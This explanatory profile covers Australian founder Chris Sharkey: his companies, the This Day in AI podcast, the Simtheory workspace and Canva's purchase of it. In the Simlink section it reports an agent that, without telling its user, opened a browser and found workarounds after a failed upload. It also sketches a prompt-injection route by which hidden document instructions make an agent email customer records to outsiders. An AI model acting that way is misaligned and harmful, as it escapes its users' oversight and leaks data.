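# Chris Sharkey: Australian software founder and co-host of This Day in AI

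## What companies did Chris Sharkey build before Simtheory?

Chris Sharkey is an Australian software founder who has started companies with his younger brother Michael (Mike) since both were young. Their most recent, Simtheory, is an AI workspace, an application where people use several AI models, their own files and connected tools in one place. The design company Canva bought Simtheory and the brothers' older marketing-software business, Ortto, in April 2026. Since 2023 they have also hosted a podcast, This Day in AI. All of this later work involves language models and AI agents. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text, code or instructions in reply to a prompt. An AI agent is a language model that is given tools and a goal and takes several steps by itself, such as looking up records and filling in a spreadsheet.

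Before Simtheory, Chris Sharkey worked on more ordinary web software for about twenty years: a holiday-rental site, a limousine network, a consultancy, and then a marketing product named Bislr, later Autopilot, and then Ortto. In a 2015 profile of Mike, Business Insider calls Chris "the tech brains" of the family businesses, and the other accounts mostly support that description.

### Stayz

Stayz was an online directory of Australian holiday houses. PhocusWire's *HomeAway buys rental rival Stayz for 200M* dates it to 2001. Owners listed their properties and travellers sent enquiries through the site. Rental Scale-Up's *How I got started* suggests why people liked it. The writer, then a traveller, asked about a house on Kangaroo Island in 2004, and the owner, who had received the enquiry as a text message while on a break, rang back about two minutes later.

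Accounts of who founded Stayz differ slightly. Business Insider, working from Mike's account, reports that the brothers built it in their teens and that Mike started it to pay for flying lessons. But Mike was 28 in 2015, so he was about 14 in 2001. The company biographies in Zippia's *Autopilot CEO and executives* describe Chris as co-founding Stayz and Mike as joining him to help it grow, which seems the likelier order of events. In Milman's *Bislr*, an interview for the site StartupSmart from about 2012, Chris speaks of Stayz in the first person singular, as a business he took "from scratch, grown it and sold it". The word "co-founding" suggests a partner, but neither the biographies nor the press reports name one from outside the family.

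Fairfax, the newspaper group that owned The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age, bought Stayz, but accounts of the price differ by millions of dollars. Mike told Business Insider that the brothers got A$17.5 million in 2006, when he was 19. Dyer, in *Fairfax Shares Down Despite Online Buy*, a 2011 report on a later Fairfax purchase, gives the price as A$14.3 million in 2005. InvestSMART's *Fairfax sells Stayz for $220m* (2013) gives $12.7 million, also in 2005. Chancellor, in *HomeAway seeking out Fairfax Media's holiday accomodation website Stayz*, gives a much lower figure of $6 million, in 2006.

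The $12.7 million figure has the best support. Crikey reported it at the time, citing Fairfax's announcement, and included enough figures to check it. Fairfax put the price at 9.5 times Stayz's forecast 2006 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which makes those earnings about $1.34 million. The Crikey article also mentions the chief executive's plans for the new year, so it must date from the end of 2005. If the sale closed a few weeks later, that would explain why Mike and the company biographies say 2006. The higher prices are harder to explain. Fairfax may have owed a further payment if the site did well, but that is a guess.

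Crikey criticised the purchase, comparing Fairfax to a losing rugby side that buys new water bottles. In December 2013 Fairfax sold Stayz to HomeAway, an American holiday-rental group, for about A$220 million, or 16.8 times the site's earnings for the 2013 financial year, as InvestSMART reported. That was eight years after the Sharkeys sold the site, not three as Business Insider says.

The price HomeAway paid also covered Occupancy, the owner of two other rental sites, which Fairfax had bought for $29.1 million in cash and shares in 2011 and merged with Stayz. When HomeAway bought the group, it had about 33,000 properties and annual revenue of A$25.4 million. The rise in value went to Fairfax, but Chris also gained credibility from Stayz. He told Milman that investors in his next company liked that he had already built and sold a business, and that Stayz had taught him to have a prototype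 ready before meeting them.

### Driven by Limo and Sharkey Media

After the sale, Chris developed Driven by Limo, a network of hire cars and limousines covering every Australian state, according to his company biography. Business Insider credits the venture to both brothers and compares it to Uber. Driven by Limo was still running in 2015, when Mike called it "a very good business for us".

Sharkey Media, the consultancy Chris and Mike founded together, had more influence on what came next. Other companies had noticed Stayz and wanted help with their own sites. Dynamic Business' *The serial web entrepreneur determined to get local businesses online* (2012) says hundreds of them approached Chris. He told Milman that he spent much of his time in agency work getting separate products, such as a blog, an analytics tool and an email service, to work together. Each client needed roughly the same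 connections, and the irritation of rebuilding them every time led to the next company.

### Bislr, later Autopilot

Bislr (pronounced "Biz-ler") began as a website builder. Chris, Mike and their oldest brother, Peter, a former corporate lawyer, wanted small businesses to be able to build a site by dragging pieces into place, with email, analytics and social-media tools already connected. By the time of the Milman interview, they had seven or eight programmers, about 150,000 lines of code and around 200 people trying the product. Chris said the code meant nothing without sales. He also said they had slowed down early on to make sure the system could handle growth, because he did not want to turn customers away later.

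In the same interview, Chris described Mike as the visionary, Peter as "focused and deliberate", and himself as "a bit more realistic". He said they argued every day and that it was fine. Peter's job was project management, which Mike described to Business Insider as keeping the other two on track.

The company's move to the United States came with its first outside investment. Mike says he wrote deliberately arrogant, swearing emails to two Australian investment firms, hoping they would reject the company so that it could qualify for a grant. Instead, he says, they asked to see the product, offered to invest, and said the company would do better in America. After about a year of building in Sydney, the company moved to San Francisco with its seven Australian engineers. Mike's story is probably embellished, but Chris shared the ambition to expand in America. He had told Milman that no single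 company dominated the American market and that they needed capital for a sustained campaign there.

Bislr launched publicly in February 2013 with US$3.5 million from a Series A, a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Southern Cross Venture Partners led the round and the American investor Tim Draper's firm took part, according to BetaKit's *Bislr Adds $3.5M Series A to Help SMBs Build & Track Social Campaigns*. Another US$1.5 million that September brought the round to US$5 million, Loeb (2013) reported in *Marketing automation company Bislr raises $1.5M*. By then the company had added AutoPilot, a tool for building automated campaigns, and the whole business later took the tool's name.

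The product kept moving between kinds of customer in these years, which the prices make plain:

| When | What it offered | Intended customer | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | Website builder with marketing tools | Home-based and small service businesses | Free, or $200 a year | Milman |
| February 2013 | Websites, campaign pages, email, testing | Small and medium businesses | $99 to $999 or more a month | BetaKit |
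| September 2013 | The same, plus automated campaigns | Companies of about 100 staff | $500 to $2,500 a month | Loeb |
| 2015 | Automated email, texts and paper mail | Businesses that might otherwise use MailChimp | $4 a month for 500 contacts, $80 for 5,000 | Business Insider |

The 2015 relaunch as Autopilot drew about 1,000 sign-ups in its first month, including 100 paying customers. By then the company had closed a second round of US$10 million. Talent4Boards reports that Rembrandt Venture Partners led the round and that the Australian fund Blackbird took part; Blackbird's *Ortto* dates the fund's first investment to 2014. Business Insider's total of US$10 million seems to count this round alone, since the recruitment site Hired gives a figure of US$15 million for the first three years, which is the sum of the two rounds. In June 2017 Blackbird led another round of US$12 million, bringing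 the total to US$32 million, according to *Sydney software startup Autopilot just raised a $US12 million round* (Yoo, 2017). That leaves about US$5 million raised between the second round and the 2017 round. Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the business-software company Salesforce, was already a shareholder by 2017 and may have invested some of it.

Chris was co-founder and chief technology officer through the Autopilot years, and Mike was chief executive, according to Salesforce Ventures. In 2012 Dynamic Business and Milman both spoke to Chris, and Dynamic Business called him Bislr's founder without qualification. From the 2013 launch onwards, reporters quoted Mike instead. One funding notice, FinSMEs' *Bislr Raises Additional $1.5M*, names Mike and Peter as the founders and leaves Chris out. This is almost certainly a mistake, because BetaKit, Blackbird and the company itself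 all name the three brothers.

Sources also disagree about when the company began, largely because they date different events. Chris told Milman that the idea came in October 2010 and serious work started in March 2011, which supports the 2011 date given by Loeb and Hired. The company's own page, Autopilot, says 2012, as do Salesforce Ventures and VentureBeat. The brothers may have formally set up the company that year, but none of the three explains the date. Ortto's *About us* says 2015, the year Autopilot's main product launched, while Dynamic Business says the brothers were designing Bislr in 2009. The best single answer is 2011, because Chris's dates are the most specific and he gave them within a year or so of the events.

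### What the software does

Marketing automation software sends messages to customers according to preset rules, triggered by what each customer does. In Loeb's example from 2013, a software company offers a free basic version of its product and wants to email more advanced tips to anyone who has used it three times, hoping some will start paying.

When a customer logs in for the third time, the product sends the marketing software an event, which is a short record of who did what and when. The software looks up the rules that depend on that event and checks their conditions, such as whether this is really the third use and whether the customer has already had the email. If the conditions hold, the software sends the email. It then records whether the customer opened the message, clicked a link or upgraded, and the result can trigger another rule, such as one that sends a text message a few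 days later to people who never opened the email. Marketers call the whole chain a customer journey. In Autopilot they drew it on the screen, and the company's stated aim was to make this as easy as drawing on a whiteboard. Messages could also be physical. Early on, Mike wanted to send a handwritten thank-you card when a customer accepted an offer by email.

Now suppose the marketer adds exceptions for anyone who already pays and anyone waiting on a complaint. The rule is now much harder to run, because payments are in the billing system, complaints are in the support system and logins are in the product itself, and each may list the same person under a different email address. A customer data platform is a database that combines the data from these separate systems into one record per customer, so the software can check every condition in one place. Without that record, the company could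 send an upgrade offer to someone who upgraded the day before.

Autopilot had aimed to give marketers this single view of the customer from the start. By 2017 it connected to Salesforce, Slack and several other services, and according to Yoo it was handling more than a billion events a month. Joining up customer records was much the same problem as joining up blogs and email tools, which Chris had met at the agency.

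### The rebuild and the name Ortto

In 2018 Chris and Mike moved back to Sydney to rebuild the product from scratch. The company says its customers needed to understand their data before they could make good use of automated journeys, so the new version combined a customer data platform, the journeys and the analytics in one system. The rebuild took about three years, and a test version (beta) of the new Autopilot opened to early users in 2021.

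On 29 March 2022 the company renamed itself Ortto. The announcement, Ortto (2022), claims more than 11,000 customers in 190 countries and US$35 million raised to date. It also includes one of Chris's few public statements about the product from this period. Quoted as chief technology officer, he describes it as "a single source of truth for customer data" and says his team built it "API first". An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program can operate another. His point was that customers' own software could make the product do anything it was capable of, using the same commands Ortto used. The release also promises "predictive AI" but doesn't specify what it would predict.

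Ortto later added two features, Talk and Knowledge Base, meant to let customers replace some of their other marketing tools. The company describes itself as profitable. Blackbird, which first invested when the business was changing its name from Bislr, now lists Ortto as acquired.

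## How did This Day in AI start, and what does Chris Sharkey do on it?

Chris and Mike Sharkey released the first episode of This Day in AI on 10 February 2023, less than a year after they had renamed their company Ortto and about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to the podcast's episode list, the first episode ran for just under an hour. It covered AI censorship (starting from jokes about poo), regulation, Google's planned chatbot Bard, and prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input so that it ignores its maker's rules).

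The notes for that episode give no reason for starting a podcast. The closest thing to a reason is the title of the last chapter of episode 9, two months later, "AI Has Brought Back Early Internet Excitement". That excitement would make sense as a motive for two people who built their first big website in 2001.

Much of the evidence about the show comes from its notes, the description and chapter list that the brothers publish with each episode. The notes are usually written on behalf of both hosts, and they aren't always serious. Anthropic's AI wrote the whole description for one episode in May 2023, and several later descriptions are also machine-written hype. In October 2023 the brothers had to add that an appearance by Ed Sheeran was a deepfake and a joke. The chapter lists are plainer and probably more reliable.

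### The format and the "average" hosts

Most episodes mix the week's AI news with the hosts' own tests of new releases. On 28 September 2023, for example, they spent about a quarter of an hour on announcements from Meta and a few minutes on ChatGPT's new ability to read images. Chris then talked for ten minutes about testing Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone could download. The brothers have also gone live straight after big OpenAI events. Many recent episode notes begin "So Chris, this week", which suggests that Mike opens the conversation and Chris reacts.

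By May 2026, This Day in AI had 142 episodes and roughly 180 hours of audio, according to its Play Podcasts listing. Most episodes run between 1 hour 4 minutes and 1 hour 24 minutes. They come out roughly weekly, with breaks, and the brothers promise only "sometimes weekly".

The episode numbers don't show how many episodes there have been. Episode 99, on 3 April 2025, opened with the question of whether the show would reach 100. The next two were numbered 99.01 and "99.02-experimental", apparently as a joke about how AI companies name their models. The brothers have kept the numbers below 100 ever since, though they had already passed 100 recordings by then, counting two live specials. Two episodes, one in April 2026 and one in May, are both numbered 99.38.

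On the show's own page, This Day in AI Podcast, the hosts call themselves "two proudly average tech enthusiasts" and add "No PhDs. No Silicon Valley insights." The Silicon Valley claim is hard to take at face value, since both hosts ran a venture-backed company in San Francisco. The disclaimer about PhDs is more informative. Chris builds products with other companies' models, and he brings that experience to the show. He has done some fine-tuning (training an existing model further on your own examples), but that is very different from designing one.

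The brothers also use the show to advertise their own product, Simtheory, which is its sponsor. Simtheory runs many companies' models, so they have more reason to make new models in general sound exciting than to favour one company.

### GambleGPT

Chris's longest-running experiment in the first year was GambleGPT, an attempt to get a language model to pick winning bets. It grew out of an episode on 10 March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4, in which the brothers discussed whether AI could choose shares or place better bets than people. They also complained about token limits, which cap how much text a model can take in at once. A betting bot would reach that cap quickly, because the past results of every runner in a race add up to a lot of text.

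By 31 March Chris had an update, in an episode that also covered how hard it was to get access to GPT-4 and build with it. Two weeks later the project was called GambleGPT, and the question was whether GPT-4's vision could help. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 could read images but hadn't opened the feature to most users. At the end of April the brothers were still asking where it was, and they didn't describe it as widely available until October, so GambleGPT presumably had to work from text.

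On 9 June the bot won, and the brothers spent 22 minutes discussing the win and what it suggested about AI reasoning. Their sources for the episode include the paper on ReAct, a method in which a model writes out a reasoning step, uses a tool to get information, reads the result and reasons again. A betting agent built this way might look up a horse's recent form, find that those races were all run on dry ground, and check the day's weather before choosing. Including the paper doesn't prove that GambleGPT worked this way, but it is the best clue to the bot's design.

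The 23 June episode reported that Chris had won $10,000 with GambleGPT while Mike was ill on holiday. This is weak evidence that the bot can pick winners. The notes don't give the stakes, the number of bets or any losses, and a single $500 bet on a 20-to-1 outsider would produce the same profit. Even a careful record would need to cover many bets. Luck alone would give a bot at least 55 wins in 100 even-money bets nearly one time in five. At the same winning rate, it would take about 400 bets for the chance of doing that well by luck to fall to roughly one in forty.

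The brothers kept gambling anyway, betting $1,000 on horse racing on 9 February 2024 to compare GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and the Chinese model Qwen 1.5. Chris then moved on to poker. On 19 July 2024 he gave a 28-minute account of playing with AI, and five days later he jokingly apologised to the poker community for ruining the online game.

### Voice clones, scam calls and a forged letter

Chris has also experimented with whether AI can pass for a person, beginning in the fifth episode of This Day in AI Podcast, in March 2023. The episode notes link to a demonstration on his YouTube channel of a chatbot using Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. A talking chatbot of that period needed one program to turn the caller's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a speech generator to read the reply aloud. Each part added a delay, and long pauses can reveal that the speaker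 is a machine.

The speech generators improved first. In August 2023 Chris looked into how AI phishing, or tricking people into handing over money or passwords, might work, and the brothers rehearsed a fake call to their mother. On 20 October 2023 they opened the show with "AI Chris", voiced by the speech generator PlayHT 2.0 Turbo. The episode also included a simulated financial scam call.

In January 2024 they began prank calling businesses, using a service called Bland.ai to ring a hardware store and a pet groomer. In February they tried again with models running on chips from Groq, which promoted its speed, to see whether shorter pauses helped. In October 2024 they compared several ways of making calls, including OpenAI's new voice system and a "digital twin" agent. One task was to book a dog groomer for a pig, which they had attempted once before. Repeating a task with newer tools is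 a decent way to notice progress, although a different person answers the phone each time.

The most alarming of these stunts came on 24 April 2026, using OpenAI's image generator, Image 2. In *This Day in AI Podcast*, Sharkey and Sharkey recount forging a letter from the local council that fooled their mother during a phone call. Chris also posted a fake development approval with the mayor's real name in a local Facebook group, then deleted it after someone tagged the mayor. The brothers called it "parody fraud".

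A stunt can answer this kind of question, because fooling one person proves that the forgery can work. One success doesn't show how often it would fool strangers, or whether a council officer would spot it. The stunt also used people who hadn't agreed to take part, which a university ethics committee would probably have stopped.

### Diss tracks and other model tests

Since 2024 the show's favourite test of a new model has been to have it write a song. Lately the song has been a diss track, a rap that insults the model's rivals. The language model writes the lyrics, and a music generator such as Suno turns them into a recording. Chris has contributed songs too, including one about cheese in April 2024 and another celebrating neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics that October.

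Writing a diss track is a reasonable test of a model because the track has to be funny, rhythmic, rude and informed about its targets, and standard maths or coding tests cover little of that. Judging the result is harder, because listeners can't easily tell whether the words or the music made a track disappointing. In November 2024 the brothers compared new versions of GPT-4o and Claude, and in the same segment they asked whether a new version of the music generator Suno was any good.

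The brothers made a cleaner comparison on 21 February 2025, when they published one track by Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and another by Claude Sonnet, and labelled Grok's "cringe". But the chapter list describes Sonnet's version as a rewrite, and if Sonnet started from Grok's draft, its task was easier.

Luck could also decide the result, because a language model gives a different answer each time it gets the same prompt. With only one song from each, one model could win even if the two were equally good. A fairer test would collect perhaps twenty songs from each, hide the names and ask people who hadn't heard the hosts' opinions to choose. The brothers have their own rating, the "boom factor", but they publish no criteria for it in the notes.

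Some of their other trials left more for listeners to check:

| Trial | Date | What the hosts did | What listeners could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine game | September 2023 to March 2024 | Chris made a game, SinkSub, with ChatDev, a team of AI agents; the show later set the task for other models | Little beyond the episodes |
| Seinfeld trivia | March 2024 | Gave Gemini 1.5 every episode of the sitcom and asked it questions | A spreadsheet of results |
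| Coding contest | January 2025 | Compared DeepSeek R1, Gemini, o1 and Claude Sonnet | Listeners voted on the winner |
| Copies of Trello and Microsoft Teams | March 2026 | Had AI build working versions, each from a single prompt | Anyone could sign up and use them |

The Seinfeld test is the best of these as evidence about a model, because its questions had right answers and the brothers posted the results in the notes for the 8 March 2024 episode of This Day in AI Podcast. The copied apps are persuasive because people could see for themselves that the video calls worked. But a working demonstration doesn't show how many attempts failed first, or whether the app would be secure with thousands of customers.

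The show is good at reporting what a new model is like to work with. In March 2026 Chris reported that a problem had taken 40 minutes with GPT-5.4, and the brothers called the model a plodder. That matters a lot to someone choosing a tool for work, and it could easily be missing from test scores. Chris also tries things that a careful person wouldn't. In December 2023, and again in February 2024, he tried to get all his files deleted by software that lets AI control a computer.

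The brothers' first impressions of a model can change quickly. On 24 April 2026, they wondered whether GPT-5.5 was vaporware because they couldn't yet use it through OpenAI's programming interface. Two weeks later, after trying it, they thought it was great.

### The audience and the latest episodes

The show grew slowly at first. It reached its goal of 100 Apple Podcasts reviews in August 2023 and had 2,000 YouTube subscribers by 6 October. The brothers were then sending out the first invitations to a listener group on the chat service Discord. They opened a community website in February 2024. They also sell merchandise, which in November 2023 included a life-size shower curtain.

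Later figures are patchier. Rephonic, a podcast directory, lists This Day in AI Podcast at 4.7 out of 5 from 523 ratings. Some listeners seem to take the hosts' advice seriously despite the "average" label. One Apple Podcasts reviewer claims, with a smiley, to base all spending on AI software on what the brothers get early access to. Fans write most podcast reviews, so this listener may not be typical.

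In January 2026 the brothers began taking registrations for a "Still Relevant" tour through a link in the This Day in AI Podcast show notes. They were still promoting it on 6 March, when they admitted they had got the link wrong. The show then stopped for seven weeks. Some time before the next episode, Chris was in Los Angeles, where he made a graffiti sign with the show's name on it, but the notes don't connect that trip with the tour.

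The podcast continued after the sale to Canva. It returned on 24 April with the forged-letter episode, for which the Sharkeys promised "regular programming (maybe)". The latest episode in the dated listings came out on 8 May. StationLM's page for This Day in AI Podcast counts 148 episodes, six more than the other directories, so there may be newer ones, though StationLM may just count differently.

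The May episode ran 47 minutes, shorter than usual, and introduced an AI co-host named Moshi. A talking model of the same name, from the French lab Kyutai, had kept interrupting the brothers in July 2024. They tried to break the new Moshi by asking about the illegal cigarette trade, and wrote in the notes that it immediately embarrassed itself. They also played "Watch My Spud", which they called the worst diss track in the show's history.

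## What is Simtheory, and why did Canva buy it?

Simtheory grew out of the tools Chris and Mike Sharkey had built to prepare This Day in AI. They released it on 8 December 2023, in their last episode of the year, and called it a "holiday gift" to listeners. People could try agents from the show, including a sports-betting agent and some "virtual girlfriends", or make their own. That day's show notes seem to be the first to mention the name Simtheory. TNW's *Canva acquires Simtheory and Ortto in a twin deal* (2026) gives the same account of the product's origins.

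In early 2024 Simtheory was mostly a collection of chatbots, with a new one for each new model. The This Day in AI Podcast notes link to one for Mistral Large on 1 March, one for Claude Opus a week later and one for Gemini 1.5 Pro by the end of the month. The links include agent numbers, which rose from 508 in mid-February to 866 on 28 March. If the site numbered its agents in order, people made about 360 in six weeks, though some may have been the brothers' own tests.

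That May, after Anthropic launched a version of Claude for teams, the hosts asked on the show whether a team should lock itself into a single model. Simtheory only makes sense if teams should avoid doing so. By August the hosts were selling it as an "AI workspace".

### How the workspace works

According to its product page, Simtheory offers Claude, GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, and lets users switch between them partway through a conversation. Switching is fairly simple because a language model doesn't retain a conversation between replies, so the application sends it the conversation so far each time. Simtheory can send the same text to a different company's model, which continues from there. A user might ask Claude to analyse a contract, then ask GPT to write the covering letter.

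Users can also set up an assistant for a particular job. Another version of the page, *Simtheory*, lists a legal adviser and a project manager as examples. The user gives the assistant written instructions and some of the firm's documents. Software of this kind usually searches the documents for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. The model itself doesn't change, so a firm can move an assistant to a newer model without rebuilding it.

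An assistant needs tools to act outside the conversation, and Simtheory connects many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Suppose a user wants to arrange a meeting. A small program called an MCP server, which connects to the calendar, sends Simtheory a list of available tools, such as finding a free time or creating an event, and the details each one needs. Simtheory passes the list to the model with the user's request. The model can't open the calendar itself, so it replies with a request to use one of the tools, with a date and some names. Simtheory sends that to the server, which creates the event and returns the result. The model then uses the result to select the next step.

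The standard saves a lot of programming. Connecting each of ten AI applications to twenty business tools would otherwise take 200 separate connections, but with MCP it takes ten clients (the part inside each application) and twenty servers. That removes much of the work Chris had complained about, rebuilding the same connections for every client in his agency days. Simtheory went further by running servers for its customers and opening an "MCP App Store". In *My 1‑year with Simtheory AI*, the user generativeaitools liked having all the functions behind one input line, with no API setup.

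The most detailed demonstration on the product page is a search for customers who may be about to leave. An assistant named Business Analyst first looks for warning signs in Snowflake, a service where companies pool their data. It reads market reports and competitors' filings, compares three data sources with 12 public filings, and finds four accounts at risk. It then drafts a plan for keeping those customers, emails a briefing to the executives, and updates the accounts' flags in Salesforce, where the sales staff will see them. With an ordinary chatbot, someone would have to copy the data in and the answers out, and update Salesforce by hand.

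This is an advertisement, so we can't learn from it whether the four accounts were really at risk. It also doesn't show anyone approving the last two steps before they happen. If one of the four were a school that had stopped using the product for the summer holidays, an analyst reading the list in a chat window would probably notice. But here the executives would already have the email, and a salesperson might be on the phone offering a discount. Simtheory promises a record of everything an agent does, which would help someone find the mistake afterwards, but refusing the agent permission to send emails would do more to prevent it.

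### Simlink and the copied apps

MCP only works with software that has an MCP server, so the brothers also tried giving the AI a whole computer. They began rolling out a "workspace computer" in November 2024 and spent 36 minutes of that week's show on it, under the chapter title "It ACTUALLY works!" A second version followed in August 2025. In September they previewed a video maker, an MCP tool that they said combined existing tools to produce documentaries, company videos and TikTok clips.

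By January 2026 they were less keen on both approaches. In their notes for 19 January, the Sharkeys called MCP "exhausting". Eleven days later, in This Day in AI Podcast's *Did Clawdbot Just Show Us the Future of AI Workers?* (2026), Mike admitted he had been wrong about computer use, in which AI reads the screen and clicks. He had expected it to get fast and cheap so quickly that nobody would bother with anything else.

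They were building a new release around Simlink, which lets Simtheory's agents work on a customer's own computer, with its files and browser. Chris explained that models have trouble finding and clicking things on a screen but are very good at filling in the settings of a typed command. Sorting 500 invoices into folders might take one such command instead of 500 separate drags with a mouse. Simlink also relies on skills, written instructions that tell a model how to do a particular job and which tools to use.

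Chris expects skills to overtake MCP, partly because a software company can decide who uses its MCP server. He complained that Atlassian, which owns the task-board app Trello, was restricting access to its server. With a skill, he said, an agent could operate Trello from the user's computer without waiting for Atlassian's permission. Atlassian could presumably still object.

He also said he had spent most of that week using GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model. Simlink loads only the skills and tools needed for the current step, so the model has less to process. Cost was a concern at the time because Clawdbot, a free assistant that also ran on people's own computers, had become very popular that month. Mike said some of its heavy users were paying as much as $750 a day for the models behind it.

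Mike described how one of these agents behaved while he was using Simlink to build a customer database. The agent couldn't upload a logo to his network storage, so without telling him, it opened a browser tab on his Mac and tried to get the image from the page. When that failed, it took a screenshot of the tab and used another tool to remove the background. Mike was impressed, but a company's security staff might be concerned, because an agent that keeps looking for ways around a technical fault may also look for ways around a restriction.

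Chris's answer was to run Simlink on dedicated machines, each restricted to one kind of work. This is sensible because the limits don't depend on what the model does. But it doesn't remove the risk. If a machine is allowed to read customer records and send emails, someone could hide instructions in a document that cause the agent to email the records to an outsider.

This conversation is also the best evidence of Chris's part in building Simtheory. He says "we" have been working on Simlink for a long time, and calls the locked-down machines "the vision I'm going for". Mike says much of his own work is on how people will use and understand the product. Their comments fit their jobs at Ortto, where Chris was chief technology officer and Mike was chief executive, but don't show who wrote which parts of Simtheory.

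On 6 March the brothers used agents to build copies of Trello and Microsoft Teams, which they named Trallo and Macrosoft Teams. Macrosoft Teams took 23 minutes to build, according to the title of This Day in AI Podcast's *We Built Microsoft Teams in 23 Minutes (And You Can Use It)*, and the episode notes offer video calls for up to 150 people. Both apps ran at Simtheory web addresses, so the workspace could apparently put an app online as well as write it. The brothers also demonstrated their normal way of working live, watching over five agents in separate tabs. This was more modest than the claim they had made fun of in January, that you could leave eight agents running a business while you slept.

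### The sale

Canva, a Sydney company, makes design software that more than 265 million people use each month. On 8 April 2026 it announced that it had bought Simtheory and Ortto, but didn't disclose either price. Its lawyers, Allens, list the two purchases separately, both completed that month, and describe the Ortto purchase as part of a deal involving the laws of several countries.

Outside reports give only rough clues to the price. McGuire (2026) counted eight AI companies that Canva had bought since 2024, including Simtheory and Ortto, for a total of more than $400 million. That averages about $50 million each, but one or two big purchases could account for most of the total. Without a price, we can't tell whether Ortto's investors made money. One of them, Blackbird, was also an early backer of Canva (Le May, *Tech unicorn Canva buys AI firm Simtheory, marketing outfit Ortto*), so it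 had a stake on both sides of the deal.

Cliff Obrecht, Canva's co-founder and chief operating officer, said Simtheory would speed up the company's change from a design platform with some AI tools into an AI platform that includes design. Canva wanted people to do a whole job in its software, and Simtheory already had agents that could work across several applications. The announcement says Simtheory had "quickly gained traction" but gives no number of users.

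Canva bought Ortto for Canva Grow, its marketing product. Canva could already help a shop design an email, and Ortto could send it to the right customers and track the results. Canva had also recently bought three other advertising businesses, MagicBrief, MangoAI and Doohly.

Canva said Ortto had more than 11,000 customers in 190 countries, and several news reports repeated the figure. But Ortto had claimed the same numbers when it changed its name in March 2022. Either the business had hardly grown in four years or nobody had updated the figure, though an outdated figure would be surprising in an announcement meant to promote the purchase.

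Independent writers put more weight on competition and money. McGuire described Canva as trying to strengthen its AI capabilities before a possible stock-market listing, which Le May reported was believed to have been delayed to 2027. Gordon (2026), in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*, reported that investors feared AI companies would take business from design software companies. Adobe's shares had fallen by more than 30% in a year, and those of Figma, another design company, by almost 85% since its listing. Constellation Research's *Canva Shakes Up MarTech Market with 2 AI and Automation Picks Ups* (2026) was more positive about the marketing side and said the deals put HubSpot, Klaviyo and Salesforce "on notice". Salesforce's investment arm had invested in Ortto.

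Both brothers joined Canva in what it called "leadership roles" across its AI and marketing technology teams. In the announcement, Canva didn't give Chris's title or say which of the two areas he would work in. Quartz (2026) names Danny Wu as the person in charge of all Canva's AI products just after the sale, so Chris wasn't given that job. Mike, as chief executive of both businesses, supplied the founders' quotes.

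### Canva AI 2.0 and the two products since

Eight days after announcing the purchases, Canva showed Canva AI 2.0 at its annual event in Los Angeles. Users describe what they want and get a design whose parts they can edit separately. The system remembers how people work and connects to services such as Gmail, Slack and Zoom. In Gordon's example, it searches for technology news overnight, identifies what is trending, then creates and schedules social media posts. Canva released it as a research preview, according to Gilbane's *Canva introduces Canva AI 2.0* (2026).

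Simtheory also sold connected apps and scheduled tasks, so the launch may include some of the Sharkeys' work. Obrecht hinted at this when Canva announced the purchases, promising that the event would include "some of our early work together", which suggests the teams had started before the deal became public.

But most of the system must have come from elsewhere. Capital Brief's *Biggest transformation yet* describes it as the result of a two-year rebuild, in which Canva turned every feature into a command that other software could call. (Chris had described Ortto as "API first" for much the same reason in 2022.) In the launch release, carried in Agile Brand Guide's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How The World Designs and Works*, Canva credits its AI lab and years of investment in design models. The lab has more than 100 researchers, according to Constellation Research's *Canva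 revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0*, which also mentions Canva's 2024 purchase of the image-generation company Leonardo AI.

Gordon writes that Canva's acquisitions, including Simtheory, helped it produce its own models. That is plausible for Leonardo AI, but it's hard to see how it could be true of Simtheory, which ran other companies' models and had belonged to Canva for about a week. Simtheory may matter more to what comes later. Forrester's *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work* (2026) judged that the immediate benefit for marketers was that they could make things faster, and that the bigger question was whether companies would use Canva to coordinate their work.

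In a statement signed "Mike & Chris", Ortto promised customers that in the short term it would remain a standalone product with the same prices and the same team supporting it. The founders also wrote of bringing what they had built into a much broader platform over time, and Canva said the team would "support and maintain" Ortto while working on Canva Grow. That wording would allow Ortto to keep running with few new features.

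Canva made no such promise about Simtheory in its announcement. Simtheory was still open to new customers a month later, when the Sharkeys used their show notes for 8 May to invite listeners to join. It isn't clear whether Canva still sells either product separately in December 2026.

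## What has Chris Sharkey said about AI progress, safety and jobs?

Chris Sharkey expects AI agents to change office work enormously, though he thinks most organisations will take a long time to adapt. He doesn't believe the agents are plotting against anyone. In March 2026 he told listeners that his own programming skills were useless.

Nearly all of this section comes from the podcast. The notes for its 2023 episodes about AI risk don't distinguish between the brothers' opinions, so this section attributes those views to "the hosts". Transcripts of one June 2023 episode and several from 2026 show which brother said what.

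### The warnings of 2023

On 31 March 2023, when the show was seven weeks old, the hosts discussed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. People in the industry disagreed about it, and The Cognitive Revolution released *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us* the same day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for two decades, argued in TIME that six months was far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI with current methods, and he wanted large training runs stopped worldwide and indefinitely.

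Judging by the chapter times in the This Day in AI Podcast episode list, the hosts spent about eight minutes on the letter and three on Yudkowsky. After the letter they turned to "Will They Take AI Models Away From Us?", and after Yudkowsky they asked how politicians who didn't understand TikTok could legislate for AI. That is a fair question, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because bad laws would not reduce the danger.

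A week later they discussed Dan Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that are good at gaining influence, until people lose control. The hosts asked whether a written constitution could restrain AI, discussed the pause again, and then talked about "Prepping for When They Take AI Away From Us".

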